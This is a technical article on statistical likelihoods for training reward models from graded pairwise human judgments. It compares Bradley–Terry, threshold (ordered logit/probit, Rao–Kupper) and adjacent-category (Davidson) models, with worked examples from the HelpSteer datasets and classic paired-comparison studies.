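# Likelihoods for graded pairwise human judgments in reward modelling

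## What is a graded pairwise judgment, and how does a reward model learn from one?

A graded pairwise judgment records which of two things a person thinks is better, and by how much. Companies that build AI language models collect these judgments in bulk. An annotator reads a prompt (a user's question or request) and two responses, picks the better response, and rates how much better it is on a short scale from "slightly better" to "much better". The company then uses the judgments to train a reward model, a neural network (usually an adapted language model) that maps a prompt and a response to one number, the reward. Responses that people like more should get higher rewards, and the company uses these rewards to train the language model itself. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

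The standard way to train a reward model comes from a statistical model of contests in which one side wins and the other loses. That model does not account for how much better the winner was.

### One annotation task, from prompt to stored label

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released a dataset of graded judgments along with its annotator guidelines. One prompt in the guidelines asks for four actions that can increase oxygen emission, listed with lower-case letters starting from d. Response 1 labels its items d to g and suggests planting trees, growing algae, creating green spaces and keeping indoor plants. Response 2 uses capital letters, and two of its four items, respiration and exercise, consume oxygen.

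The annotator judges each response on four criteria, in order of priority: instruction following, correctness, formatting, and clarity. They then choose one of six statements, ranging from "Response 1 is much better than Response 2" to the reverse, and write a short justification. For the oxygen list, the guidelines give "much better". A seventh option, "Neither response is valid", is for pairs too bad to rank. There is no option for a tie.

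The guidelines define the grades by kinds of fault. "Slightly better" applies when both responses are equally correct and follow the prompt equally well, and the differences are minor or a matter of taste. "Better" applies when one response is clearly better but the other is still appropriate. "Much better" applies, among other cases, when one response is correct and the other is not. These definitions don't set the size of the steps, so the distance from "slightly better" to "better" need not equal the distance from "better" to "much better".

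Three to five annotators grade each pair of responses. The dataset codes "Response 1 is much better" as −3, but here we flip the sign so that positive numbers favour the first response. The grade Z then runs from −3 to +3. The final grade is the average of the three individual grades closest to each other, rounded to a whole number. For example, if four annotators give +3, +2, +2 and −1, the first three grades average 2.33 and the final grade is +2. If the three closest grades span more than two points, the pair is discarded, which happened to 10% of tasks.

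| Statement | Code in the dataset | Grade Z | Yes/no record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 is much better | −3 | +3 | first chosen |
| Response 1 is better | −2 | +2 | first chosen |
| Response 1 is slightly better | −1 | +1 | first chosen |
| (no such option; arises from averaging) | 0 | 0 | none: pair dropped |
| Response 2 is slightly better | 1 | −1 | second chosen |
| Response 2 is better | 2 | −2 | second chosen |
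| Response 2 is much better | 3 | −3 | second chosen |

Because of this cleaning, the training data understate how much the annotators disagreed. Their agreement, measured by weighted Cohen's κ (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.489 for the raw grades. Removing outliers and contested pairs raised it to 0.843, and removing the zeros as well raised it to 0.878.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a larger successor, uses the same scale. It contains 40,476 pairs judged by more than 6,400 annotators, with responses from 17 language models. One vendor handled annotation for three of the dataset's four parts, where the grades cluster near −2 and +2. Another vendor handled the multilingual part, where the grades peak near 0. The paper suggests that the first vendor may have trained its annotators to state stronger preferences, or that the multilingual prompts may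 have been easier, so the responses differed less in quality. If the difference comes from the vendors, a "+2" does not represent the same strength of preference in both workforces.

Graded labels are in current use. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a reward model trained partly on HelpSteer3, with a six-step ranking score that runs from one response being "far superior" to the other being "far superior". *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) still relies on RLHF and newly collected preference data for its chat training.

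### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

Nobody observes a reward. It is latent: a number that the model supposes each response to have, and that has to be inferred from people's choices. Write r₁ and r₂ for the latent rewards of the two responses and Δ = r₁ − r₂ for the reward difference. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and Ernst Zermelo had studied in the 1920s, turns the difference into a probability:

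P(first response preferred) = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. At Δ = 0, a judge is equally likely to prefer either response. At Δ = 1, e^(−1) is about 0.368, so the chance that a judge prefers the first response is 1/1.368, or about 73%. The chance rises to 88% at Δ = 2 and 95% at Δ = 3. The Elo rating system in chess uses the same curve in different units, with Δ = 1 corresponding to a gap of about 174 points.

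*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions under which human choices follow this curve. Each response has a true reward. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the reward of each response and picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution across annotators, the result is the Bradley–Terry formula. If it follows a normal distribution, the result is an older model by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. Under these assumptions, the spread of annotators' biases sets the unit of reward, and a large Δ is a reward gap that few annotators' biases are big enough to reverse.

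We estimate Δ using the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed judgments under the model. Suppose four people compare the same two responses and three prefer the first. For a given Δ, the probability of those four choices is σ(Δ)³ × (1 − σ(Δ)), which is 0.063 at Δ = 0, 0.105 at Δ = 1 and 0.081 at Δ = 2. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the value of Δ that makes this probability largest, which is Δ ≈ 1.10, where σ(Δ) = 3/4.

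For a whole dataset the probabilities multiply, so it is easier to add their logarithms. Training a network means minimising a loss, hence the minus sign. The loss for one pair, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives step by step, is the negative log-likelihood:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the network scores the first response 1 point higher than the second, the loss is 0.31 when the judge chose the first and 1.31 when the judge chose the second. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss.

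In reward modelling there are rarely four judgments to count. Sun and colleagues contrast Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where 130 language models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, with a typical preference dataset, where each response appears in only one comparison. The likelihood of a single yes/no choice is σ(Δ), which rises with Δ and never peaks. The network limits the estimate because it has to score similar responses similarly. When judges agree on nine out of ten pairs of a certain kind, the network learns a larger Δ for that kind of pair than when they agree on six. Yes/no labels therefore carry some information about the size of Δ, through how often people agree.

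Pairwise judgments give no information about the overall level of reward for a prompt. Adding the same constant to the rewards of both responses leaves their difference, Δ, unchanged, and the constant may differ from prompt to prompt. One reward model trained on the HelpSteer2 data gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on a benchmark, and Wang and colleagues caution that a score is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

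### What a yes/no label leaves out

According to Lambert, the most common practice with graded data is to keep the direction of each preference and discard its strength. In a second pair from the HelpSteer2 guidelines, both responses explain photosynthesis correctly, but the first is "slightly better" for its formatting and a few extra facts. This gap is much smaller than the one in the pair with the oxygen list, which makes false claims and ignores an instruction. Without the strengths, both pairs are recorded only as a preference for the first response, so the loss treats them alike.

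Agreement rates can partly make up for this, since judges probably split more often over the photosynthesis answers. But judges can also agree almost unanimously on a slight preference. If two responses are identical except for one typing error, almost everyone would prefer the clean one and call it slightly better. A Bradley–Terry model would infer a large Δ from those near-unanimous choices, and only the grades would show that the judges considered the difference small.

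The grades seem to track real differences between responses. HelpSteer2's annotators also rated each response separately for helpfulness on a five-point scale, and the stored preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two ratings. Of the strong preferences, 93.4% were in pairs whose helpfulness ratings differed by 3 or 4 points. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because the same people gave both judgments in the same task. The comparisons also captured differences that the separate ratings missed. In 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores, annotators still showed a consistent preference.

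Ties are handled worse than weak preferences. Wang and colleagues left out a tie option to discourage fence-sitting and make annotators look more closely. Annotators who found two responses otherwise equal had to choose the shorter one, so a lack of preference was recorded as a slight preference for brevity. Some annotators wrote in their justifications that the responses were equal anyway. The average score can still round to zero, as when three annotators choose −1, −1 and +1. These zeros made up 22% of the samples, and Wang and colleagues dropped them all before training as low-confidence labels. But when careful judges divide evenly on a pair, that is good evidence that its Δ is near zero.

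### When the size of a difference matters

None of this matters much when a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. For example, a system that generates sixteen responses to one prompt and shows the user the highest-scoring one will choose the same response if every reward is doubled, cubed, or transformed in any other way that preserves the order. Sun and colleagues argue on this basis that the Bradley–Terry model isn't necessary, since a reward that is correct up to an increasing transformation is enough for finding good responses. The usual benchmarks for reward models also test order, by counting how often the better response gets the higher score.

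In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the sizes of reward differences matter. The language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty (the KL penalty) for drifting too far from the original model. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from the known result that the ideal trained model multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(r/γ), where r is the response's reward and γ is the strength of the penalty. With γ = 1, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds between two responses by 2.7, and a difference of 2 multiplies them by 7.4. Doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving γ, so a developer can correct a wrong overall scale by tuning γ, but tuning γ cannot undo a distortion that stretches some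 differences more than others.

The size of the differences between rewards also affects how quickly a language model learns from them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that training with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can still be arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal rewards to the responses that the language model is likely to produce. Their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, supported this.

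The dependence on reward size comes from the algorithm, though, and can be removed. A popular method, GRPO, samples a group of responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's mean. If three responses get rewards of 0, 1 and 10, the middle one falls below the mean and becomes less likely. If the rewards are 0, 9 and 10, it lies above the mean and becomes more likely, even though the order is the same. *GOPO* (2026) replaces the rewards with their ranks within the group, on the ground that order is the most reliable thing a reward model learns from pairwise preferences, and reports faster and better training than GRPO. Using ranks is reasonable when there is little reason to trust the sizes of the rewards, but it also discards anything the reward model could have learned about those sizes from graded judgments.

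RLHF maximises the average reward over many prompts, so the sizes of reward differences matter whatever the algorithm. A change to the language model that gains 1 on one prompt and loses 3 on another counts as a loss. The unknown constant for each prompt cancels out of this sum. Sizes also matter when rewards for different objectives are added. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compare a response that beats a reference answer 90% of the time on each of two properties, say helpfulness and harmlessness, with one that does so 45% of the time on the first property and 99% on the second. The two responses have equal summed Bradley–Terry rewards, though the second loses more often than it wins on the first property. They conclude that Bradley–Terry rewards are not automatically utilities, and they transform the rewards before adding them. Scale can also distort the sum. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that rescaling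 the rewards alone can change the ordering GRPO produces.

### Two ways to use the grade

A developer who has collected grades and wants reward differences of the right size can train on the grades in two ways. One is to keep the yes/no loss and adjust it by hand, with a margin, a weight or a soft label for each grade. The other is to specify the probability of each grade at every value of the reward difference Δ, and choose the rewards that make the observed grades most probable.

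In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) criticise the hand adjustments as ad hoc because they aren't based on any account of how people produce grades. They present their alternative as the first principled framework for training reward models on such scales, although statisticians have had probability models for paired comparisons with ties since the 1960s. In any such model, the loss for a pair with grade z is −log P(Z = z | Δ), and the seven probabilities add up to one for each Δ. The formula doesn't specify how each probability should change with Δ.

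## How do threshold models explain a grade?

A threshold model derives the seven probabilities from a description of how a judge chooses a grade. The judge forms an impression of how much better one response is than the other. This impression is the true reward difference Δ plus some error. Fixed thresholds divide the possible impressions into intervals, and the judge reports the grade for the interval that contains the impression. Teachers convert exam marks into letter grades in much the same way, except that the judge's impression is not recorded.

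Psychologists and statisticians built this model in parts between the 1920s and the 1990s, and it is easiest to follow if we add the parts in the same order.

### A noisy impression and a zone for ties

The noise in threshold models came before the thresholds. L. L. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) is about judging qualities that have no physical measure, such as the excellence of handwriting. Thurstone supposed that each specimen sets off a reaction in the observer, which he called the discriminal process, and he left open whether it was psychical, neural, chemical or electrical. The reaction to the same specimen can vary from one occasion to the next, so an observer will sometimes prefer the worse of two specimens.

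In our notation, the judge's impression is Δ + ε, where ε is random noise, and the judge prefers the first response when Δ + ε is above zero. If the noise is standard normal, as in Thurstone's model, this happens with probability Φ(Δ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Standard logistic noise gives the Bradley–Terry model.

Neither model allows a tie, because a continuous impression is almost never exactly zero. In 1960 W. A. Glenn and H. A. David modified Thurstone's model so that the judge declares a tie whenever the impression lies between −α and α, where α is positive. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, applies this version to 303 students in Vienna who compared pairs of foreign universities as places to spend a semester. Between London and Paris, 186 students chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. Cattelan fitted the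 model to all fifteen pairs at once and estimated London's lead over Paris as 0.43 and α as 0.153, both in standard deviations of the noise. These estimates imply that 61% of students prefer London, 28% prefer Paris and 11% have no preference. The actual shares were 61%, 30% and 9%.

P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper published the logistic version in 1967. As Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, recount, Rao and Kupper argued that some judges' perception is not sharp enough to detect small differences, and they described α as a "threshold of sensory perception". Their model has three probabilities:

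P(first preferred) = σ(Δ − α)

P(second preferred) = σ(−Δ − α)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) σ(Δ − α) σ(−Δ − α), where ν = e^α

The third formula is one minus the sum of the other two, rearranged. Rao and Kupper wrote the model in terms of strengths λ = e^r, which makes the first probability λ₁/(λ₁ + νλ₂). If α = 0, then ν = 1, there are no ties and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. If α = 0.5 and Δ = 1, judges prefer the first response 62.2% of the time and the second 18.2% of the time, and declare a tie 19.5% of the time. Two equally good responses tie with probability (ν − 1)/(ν + 1), which is 24.5% for α = 0.5.

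### From three outcomes to seven

A threshold model with two cut points can be extended to six, which separate the seven grades of a scale like HelpSteer2's: strong, moderate and mild preferences on each side, with "no preference" in the middle. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, set out the general model for such scales. He called it a cumulative link model because it specifies cumulative probabilities, meaning the probability of a given grade or any grade beyond it.

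Let ζ_k be the threshold that the impression must exceed for the grade to be k or higher. Seven grades need six thresholds, ζ₋₂ to ζ₃, since every grade is at least −3. With logistic noise,

P(Z ≥ k) = P(Δ + ε > ζ_k) = σ(Δ − ζ_k)

The probability of exactly grade k is the probability of reaching k minus the probability of reaching k + 1:

P(Z = k) = σ(Δ − ζ_k) − σ(Δ − ζ_{k+1})

This is the ordered logit model, in which the first term is 1 for the lowest grade and the second term is 0 for the highest grade.

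Suppose the thresholds are −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and Δ = 1. The probability of at least +2 is σ(1 − 1.5) = 37.75%, and the probability of +3 is σ(1 − 3) = 11.92%. The difference, 25.8%, is the probability of exactly +2. The same calculation gives all the other entries:

| Grade Z | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impression | below −3 | −3 to −1.5 | −1.5 to −0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 3 | above 3 |
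| Δ = 0 | 4.7% | 13.5% | 19.5% | 24.5% | 19.5% | 13.5% | 4.7% |
| Δ = 1 | 1.8% | 5.8% | 10.7% | 19.5% | 24.5% | 25.8% | 11.9% |
| Δ = 2 | 0.7% | 2.3% | 4.7% | 10.7% | 19.5% | 35.4% | 26.9% |

At Δ = 1 the most common grade is +2, even though Δ lies in the interval for +1. The interval for +2 is wider, so more of the noisy impressions fall in it. A grade therefore doesn't directly measure the reward difference, and the grade predicted by even a correct model will often differ from an individual judge's.

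The probabilities of the three positive grades at Δ = 1 add up to 62.2%, the same as in the Rao–Kupper model with α = 0.5. If a developer merges "slightly better", "better" and "much better", the remaining three outcomes still follow a threshold model with the same Δ.

The ordered logit also predicts that increasing Δ by 1 multiplies the odds of at least a given grade by e, about 2.7, whichever grade is chosen. Data can contradict this. In the example, going from Δ = 1 to Δ = 2 raises the odds of a +3 from 0.135 to 0.368, and the odds of at least a tie from 4.5 to 12.2. Christensen's *Cumulative Link Models for Ordinal Regression with the R Package ordinal* explains that Peter McCullagh named the general regression model the "proportional odds" model in 1980 for this reason. Christensen's software can drop the restriction and let a variable have a different effect at each threshold, or let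 the amount of noise vary between observations.

The second option matters for the two responses that differ only by a typing error. With the thresholds above, the probability of "slightly better" is at most 24.5%, whatever the value of Δ. If nearly all judges call the clean response slightly better, the noise for that pair must be smaller than usual, which a model with the same noise for every pair cannot represent.

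### Typewriter ribbons, and normal noise

Agresti tried the model on a 1958 experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon in pairs, using the seven-grade scale. Twelve preferred ribbon 3 to ribbon 4 strongly, thirteen moderately and one mildly. Three had no preference, and one moderately preferred ribbon 4.

The ordered logit has seven free parameters here: four for the ribbons' relative merits, since only differences count, and three for the thresholds, which Agresti assumed were symmetric about zero. He estimated a merit difference of 1.94 between ribbons 3 and 4, and thresholds of ±0.37, ±0.83 and ±2.40. These values predict 11.6 strong and 11.0 moderate preferences for ribbon 3; the data contain 12 and 13. Over all ten pairs, the model's goodness-of-fit statistic was 49.8 on 53 degrees of freedom, about what a correct model would give, though many cells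 of the table held few judgments.

The estimated steps are uneven. "Mild preference" covers an interval 0.46 wide and "moderate preference" one 1.57 wide. If Agresti had set the grades to 1, 2 and 3 by hand, he would have assumed equal steps, which these secretaries apparently didn't use.

He also fitted the ordered probit, which replaces the logistic noise with normal noise:

P(Z ≥ k) = Φ(Δ − ζ_k)

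The probit estimates were 1.10 for the difference between ribbons 3 and 4, and ±0.22, ±0.49 and ±1.38 for the thresholds. They are much smaller than the logit estimates, mostly because the two models use different units. Standard logistic noise has a standard deviation of about 1.8, while standard normal noise has a standard deviation of 1. Dividing the logit estimate of 1.94 by 1.8 gives 1.08, close to the probit's 1.10. The probit fitted about as well, with a statistic of 54.8, so this dataset gives little reason to choose between the two.

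Both fits treat the 300 judgments as independent, although the same 30 people judged every pair. Agresti points out that this makes the standard errors invalid, but the estimates still converge to the right values if the model holds. Preference datasets have the same problem when one annotator grades many pairs.

### The loss and its gradient

To train a reward model on a grade k, a developer minimises

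loss = −log [σ(Δ − ζ_k) − σ(Δ − ζ_{k+1})]

The slope of this loss has a simple form. Write a for σ(Δ − ζ_k) and b for σ(Δ − ζ_{k+1}). The derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ), so the derivative of log(a − b) with respect to Δ is [a(1 − a) − b(1 − b)]/(a − b), which simplifies to 1 − a − b. Since a is the probability of grade k or higher, and b the probability of a grade above k,

d loss / dΔ = P(Z > k) − P(Z < k)

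Training lowers the reward difference Δ if the model predicted a higher grade than the judge gave, and raises Δ if it predicted a lower one. At Δ = 1 in the running example, a grade of 0 gives a slope of 0.62 − 0.18 = 0.44, so training lowers Δ. A grade of +3 gives a slope of −0.88, so training raises Δ. A grade of +1 gives a slope of exactly zero, because Δ = 1 is the midpoint of that grade's interval. The gradients that Chen and colleagues derived for wins and ties in the Rao–Kupper model are the three-outcome case of the same formula.

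The likelihood of a single +2 grade peaks at a finite score difference, Δ = 2.25, which is the midpoint of the grade's interval. If the network scores a pair 5 points apart and the judge calls it "better", training will reduce the difference. Only the two end grades behave like yes/no labels, with a likelihood that keeps rising as the difference grows in the preferred direction.

Training also adjusts the thresholds by gradient. Each judgment lowers the threshold below its reported grade and raises the one above it, which widens that grade's interval. Judgments with neighbouring grades move the same thresholds the other way, and the thresholds settle where these gradients cancel.

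With normal noise the procedure is the same, but surprising grades have more influence. The slope of the logit loss stays between −1 and 1. The slope of the probit loss for a +3 grows roughly in proportion to the gap between Δ and the threshold, because a normal distribution makes very large errors much less likely than a logistic one. One careless annotator can therefore distort a probit fit more than a logit fit.

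### Learned thresholds in a neural reward model

Agresti estimated one merit parameter for each ribbon. A reward model has to score responses that nobody has graded, so Afsharrad and colleagues replace these parameters with a neural network and put the difference between its rewards for the two responses into the ordered-logit formula as Δ. They train language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the seven-grade labels of HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3.

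Gradient descent trains the network's weights and the thresholds together, on the same loss. If it updated the thresholds directly, a step could put them in the wrong order. Moving ζ₂ below ζ₁, for instance, would make the probability of grade +1 negative. To prevent this, Afsharrad and colleagues train unrestricted numbers α and define each threshold as the one before it plus e^α, which is always positive. In the symmetric version, the thresholds 0.5, 1.5 and 3 correspond to α₁ = log 0.5 = −0.69, α₂ = log 1 = 0 and α₃ = log 1.5 = 0.41, and the negative thresholds are their mirror images.

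They found that the thresholds needed a learning rate of 0.001, a thousand times the network's. They also add a penalty on the squared thresholds. They prove that without it, the thresholds and rewards can grow without limit when the network orders every training pair correctly. In their training runs, the inner thresholds settled first and the outer ones later, sometimes in sudden jumps. The rewards became unreliable during these jumps, so they excluded checkpoints saved then when choosing a final model.

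A developer can learn all six thresholds freely, or learn three and set the other three to their negatives. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the thresholds must be symmetric if the judgments are. Judgments are symmetric if swapping the two responses, which turns Δ into −Δ, also turns each grade k into −k. The probability of k or higher at Δ must then equal the probability of −k or lower at −Δ. Under the ordered logit, the first probability is σ(Δ − ζ_k) and the second is 1 − σ(−Δ − ζ_{1−k}), which equals σ(Δ + ζ_{1−k}). These are equal for every Δ only if ζ_{1−k} = −ζ_k, so ζ₀ = −ζ₁, ζ₋₁ = −ζ₂ and ζ₋₂ = −ζ₃.

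Free thresholds can be asymmetric, but asymmetry requires that the order of the responses matters, as when annotators favour whichever one they read first. Agresti handles order effects with a single extra parameter that shifts every threshold by the same amount, which makes four parameters instead of six. Afsharrad and colleagues defend free thresholds by suggesting that annotators may be more cautious about strong endorsement than about strong criticism. This isn't convincing, because strongly endorsing the first response in a comparison is the same act as strongly criticising the second, so such caution would move the outer thresholds on both sides equally. In their benchmark tests, the symmetric version usually did better than the free one.

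The case for letting thresholds differ between groups of judges is stronger. Cattelan describes models in which judges agree about the merits of the objects but have their own thresholds because they use the scale differently. If HelpSteer3's two annotation vendors taught their staff different ideas of "better", separate thresholds for each vendor could account for the difference and keep the rewards comparable. Afsharrad and colleagues learn one set of thresholds for all judges.

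### How new is the framework?

Afsharrad and colleagues call their framework the first principled one. They acknowledge that ordinal regression is an established field and cite McCullagh's 1980 paper, but write that "this machinery has not been applied to preference learning". This is wrong if it refers to preferences in general. Their probability formula is the same as Agresti's, with the same number of grades, and their symmetry theorem is the logistic case of a condition that Agresti derived for any symmetric noise distribution. Agresti credits Gerhard Tutz with using the ordered logit for paired comparisons in 1986. Their 2026 paper does not cite Agresti, Tutz, Glenn and David, or Rao and Kupper.

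Machine learning has closer precedents. In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), Bıyık, Palan and colleagues taught robots a person's reward function from choices between two movements, and added an "About Equal" answer to their probability model of those choices. In 2024, Chen and colleagues used the Rao–Kupper likelihood in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. They allowed three outcomes and set the threshold by hand at ν = 3, assuming that equally good responses tie half the time.

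Afsharrad and colleagues make a narrower contribution. They applied the seven-grade likelihood to a neural reward model for language, learned the thresholds along with the rewards, and compared the result with the usual hand adjustments. This is useful engineering, and it lets reward modelling researchers draw on decades of statistical work on when the threshold model holds and how to test it.

### The all-threshold loss

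Afsharrad and colleagues also test a second loss, which Rennie and Srebro, in *Loss Functions for Preference Levels*, had studied in 2005 for predicting film ratings. The all-threshold loss breaks a grade into six yes/no questions: is it at least −2, at least −1, and so on up to +3? A grade of +2 answers yes to the first five and no to the last. Each answer gets an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss with its threshold subtracted from Δ, and the all-threshold loss is the sum of the six:

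loss = −Σ_{j ≤ k} log σ(Δ − ζ_j) − Σ_{j > k} log σ(ζ_j − Δ)

The sum is not the negative log-probability of a grade. Adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities, which is correct only for independent events. The six answers are far from independent, because a grade that is at least +2 is also at least +1. At Δ = 1 in the running example, the six probabilities for a grade of +2 multiply to 15.4%, whereas the probability of that grade is 25.8%. The products for all seven grades total 62%. The other 38% belongs to contradictory sets of answers, such as "at least +2 but not at least +1", which no judge can give.

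The two losses also respond differently to surprises. The slope of the all-threshold loss works out as the average grade that the ordered logit predicts minus the grade that the judge gave. At Δ = 1 the predicted average is 0.84, so the slopes are:

| Grade given | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of likelihood loss | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.88 |
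| Slope of all-threshold loss | 3.84 | 2.84 | 1.84 | 0.84 | −0.16 | −1.16 | −2.16 |

A stray grade of −3 has about twice the influence of a grade of 0 under the likelihood, and more than four times the influence under the all-threshold loss. This extra influence may help if large disagreements are informative and hurt if they are mostly mistakes.

If the ordered logit is true, the all-threshold loss is still lowest on average at the true reward differences and thresholds, because each of its six terms is a correct likelihood for its own yes/no question. Statisticians call a sum of this kind a composite likelihood. It generally gives less precise estimates than the full likelihood from the same data.

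Rennie and Srebro aimed instead to predict ratings with a small average error in stars. They showed that the all-threshold loss is an upper bound on this error. On the MovieLens film ratings, it clearly beat the immediate-threshold loss, which uses only the thresholds on either side of the reported grade, but the advantage nearly vanished when they measured how often the predicted rating was exactly right. Pedregosa, Bach and Gramfort (2014), in *On the Consistency of Ordinal Regression Methods*, later proved that both the all-threshold loss and the ordered-logit likelihood lead to the smallest possible average error, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible predictor. Their result is about predicting the grade, not about estimating Δ, which a reward model needs to get right.

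Afsharrad and colleagues left out the immediate-threshold loss because it performed poorly on film ratings. But with logistic noise, the ordered-logit loss they recommend equals the immediate-threshold loss plus a term that depends only on the width of the grade's interval. The two losses therefore train the rewards identically when the thresholds are fixed, and differ only in how they train the thresholds.

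Their printed formula for the all-threshold loss also seems to contain an error. They number the thresholds −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, and a grade passes only the thresholds numbered below it. Grades 0 and +1 therefore pass the same three thresholds and receive the same loss, which contradicts their likelihood formula. If their code followed the printed rule, their experiments may understate how well this loss performs.

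Dividing each of the seven products by their sum turns them into proper probabilities, but gives an adjacent-category model rather than an ordered logit. This is the other type of model that Agresti fitted to the typewriter ribbon data. The odds of grade k against grade k − 1 become e^(Δ − ζ_k), so the log-odds between neighbouring grades are linear in Δ.

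## How do adjacent-category models explain a grade, and how do they differ from threshold models?

An adjacent-category model has no latent impression and no cut points. It describes the odds between neighbouring grades. As Δ grows, "much better" becomes more likely relative to "better", "better" relative to "slightly better", and so on down the scale. The probability of grade k is

P(Z = k) = exp(α_k + δ_k Δ) / D(Δ)

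where D(Δ) is the sum of the numerators for all seven grades, so that the probabilities add up to one. The intercept α_k determines how common grade k is when the two responses are equally good. The slope δ_k determines how strongly Δ favours that grade. Slopes must increase with the grade, or a larger Δ would not favour higher grades. If the order of the two responses doesn't matter, the intercepts are symmetric (α₋ₖ = α_k) and the slopes are mirror images (δ₋ₖ = −δ_k).

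The simplest version spaces the slopes evenly, with δ_k = k/2. The factor of one half only sets the unit of reward, because doubling every slope and halving every Δ leaves the probabilities unchanged. The model derived above from the all-threshold loss has slopes of k, so its Δ is half as large.

### Davidson's model of ties

With two outcomes, the slopes are ½ and −½ and the intercepts are equal. The probability of preferring the first response is then e^(Δ/2) / (e^(Δ/2) + e^(−Δ/2)), which is σ(Δ), the Bradley–Terry model. With three outcomes the tie has a slope of zero, and the result is the model that R. R. Davidson published in 1970:

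P(first preferred) = e^(Δ/2) / D

P(tie) = τ / D

P(second preferred) = e^(−Δ/2) / D, where D = e^(Δ/2) + e^(−Δ/2) + τ

In terms of strengths λ = e^r, the three probabilities are proportional to λ₁, τ√(λ₁λ₂) and λ₂. The parameter τ controls how common ties are. Two equally good responses tie with probability τ/(2 + τ).

Chen and colleagues trace Davidson's model to the choice axiom of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, whereas Rao and Kupper started from a theory of perception. The axiom requires the odds between two options to equal the ratio of their strengths, whatever else is on offer. The odds between "first preferred" and "second preferred" should therefore be λ₁/λ₂, or e^Δ, even when judges may also declare a tie. The Rao–Kupper model breaks this rule. In the earlier example with α = 0.5 and Δ = 1, the odds were 62.2 to 18.2, or 3.4, where the axiom requires 2.7. Davidson's formula follows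 from the axiom and one more requirement, that the probability of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the two preference probabilities. As a result, the judges who express a preference follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, a property that Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) list in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*.

A judge can also produce such answers by making two independent yes/no judgments and declaring a tie if they disagree. If v is the rating difference, a win then has probability σ(v)², a loss σ(−v)² and a draw 2σ(v)σ(−v), which is Davidson's model with τ = 2 and Δ = 2v. Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, worked out this model to make sense of the Elo system, which counts a draw as half a win without specifying how likely a draw is.

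The same idea extends to seven grades. If a judge makes six independent yes/no judgments, the grade can be the number in favour of the first response minus three, which ranges from −3 to +3. This grade follows an adjacent-category model with evenly spaced slopes. Its intercepts are the logarithms of 1, 6, 15, 20, 15, 6 and 1, the numbers of ways to reach each count. Real judges presumably don't grade this way, and the model allows any other symmetric intercepts.

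### Strength inside the logistic function

The loss for a pair with grade k is log D(Δ) − α_k − δ_k Δ. The derivative of log D(Δ) is the average of the slopes, weighted by the probability of each grade, so

d loss / dΔ = E[δ_Z] − δ_k

The slope of the loss is the expected score minus the score of the grade that the judge gave. With evenly spaced slopes, it is half the difference between the predicted average grade and the actual grade. The all-threshold loss has a slope of the same form, but its average comes from the ordered logit. Elo updates also have this form, since a player's rating changes in proportion to the actual score minus the expected score. *G-Elo* (Szczecinski, 2022) uses the adjacent-category model to rate teams by margin of victory because, unlike the threshold model, it keeps this simple update.

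The predicted average grade always rises with Δ, so the loss for a single pair has no false minima. Training moves Δ towards the value at which the predicted average equals the judge's grade. For a grade of +3, no finite Δ does this, so the likelihood keeps rising with Δ, as it does in the ordered logit.

The model also makes a sharp prediction about direction. Take only the judges who chose strength k, in either direction. Grades k and −k have the same intercept, which cancels when we divide their probabilities:

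P(Z = k) / P(Z = −k) = e^(kΔ)

P(first preferred | strength k) = σ(kΔ)

Given the strength, the direction of the preference follows the Bradley–Terry model with Δ multiplied by k. At Δ = 1, the first response wins 73% of the "slightly better" grades, 88% of the "better" grades and 95% of the "much better" grades. The loss for a graded pair therefore splits into two parts:

loss = −log P(strength k | Δ) − log σ(kΔ)

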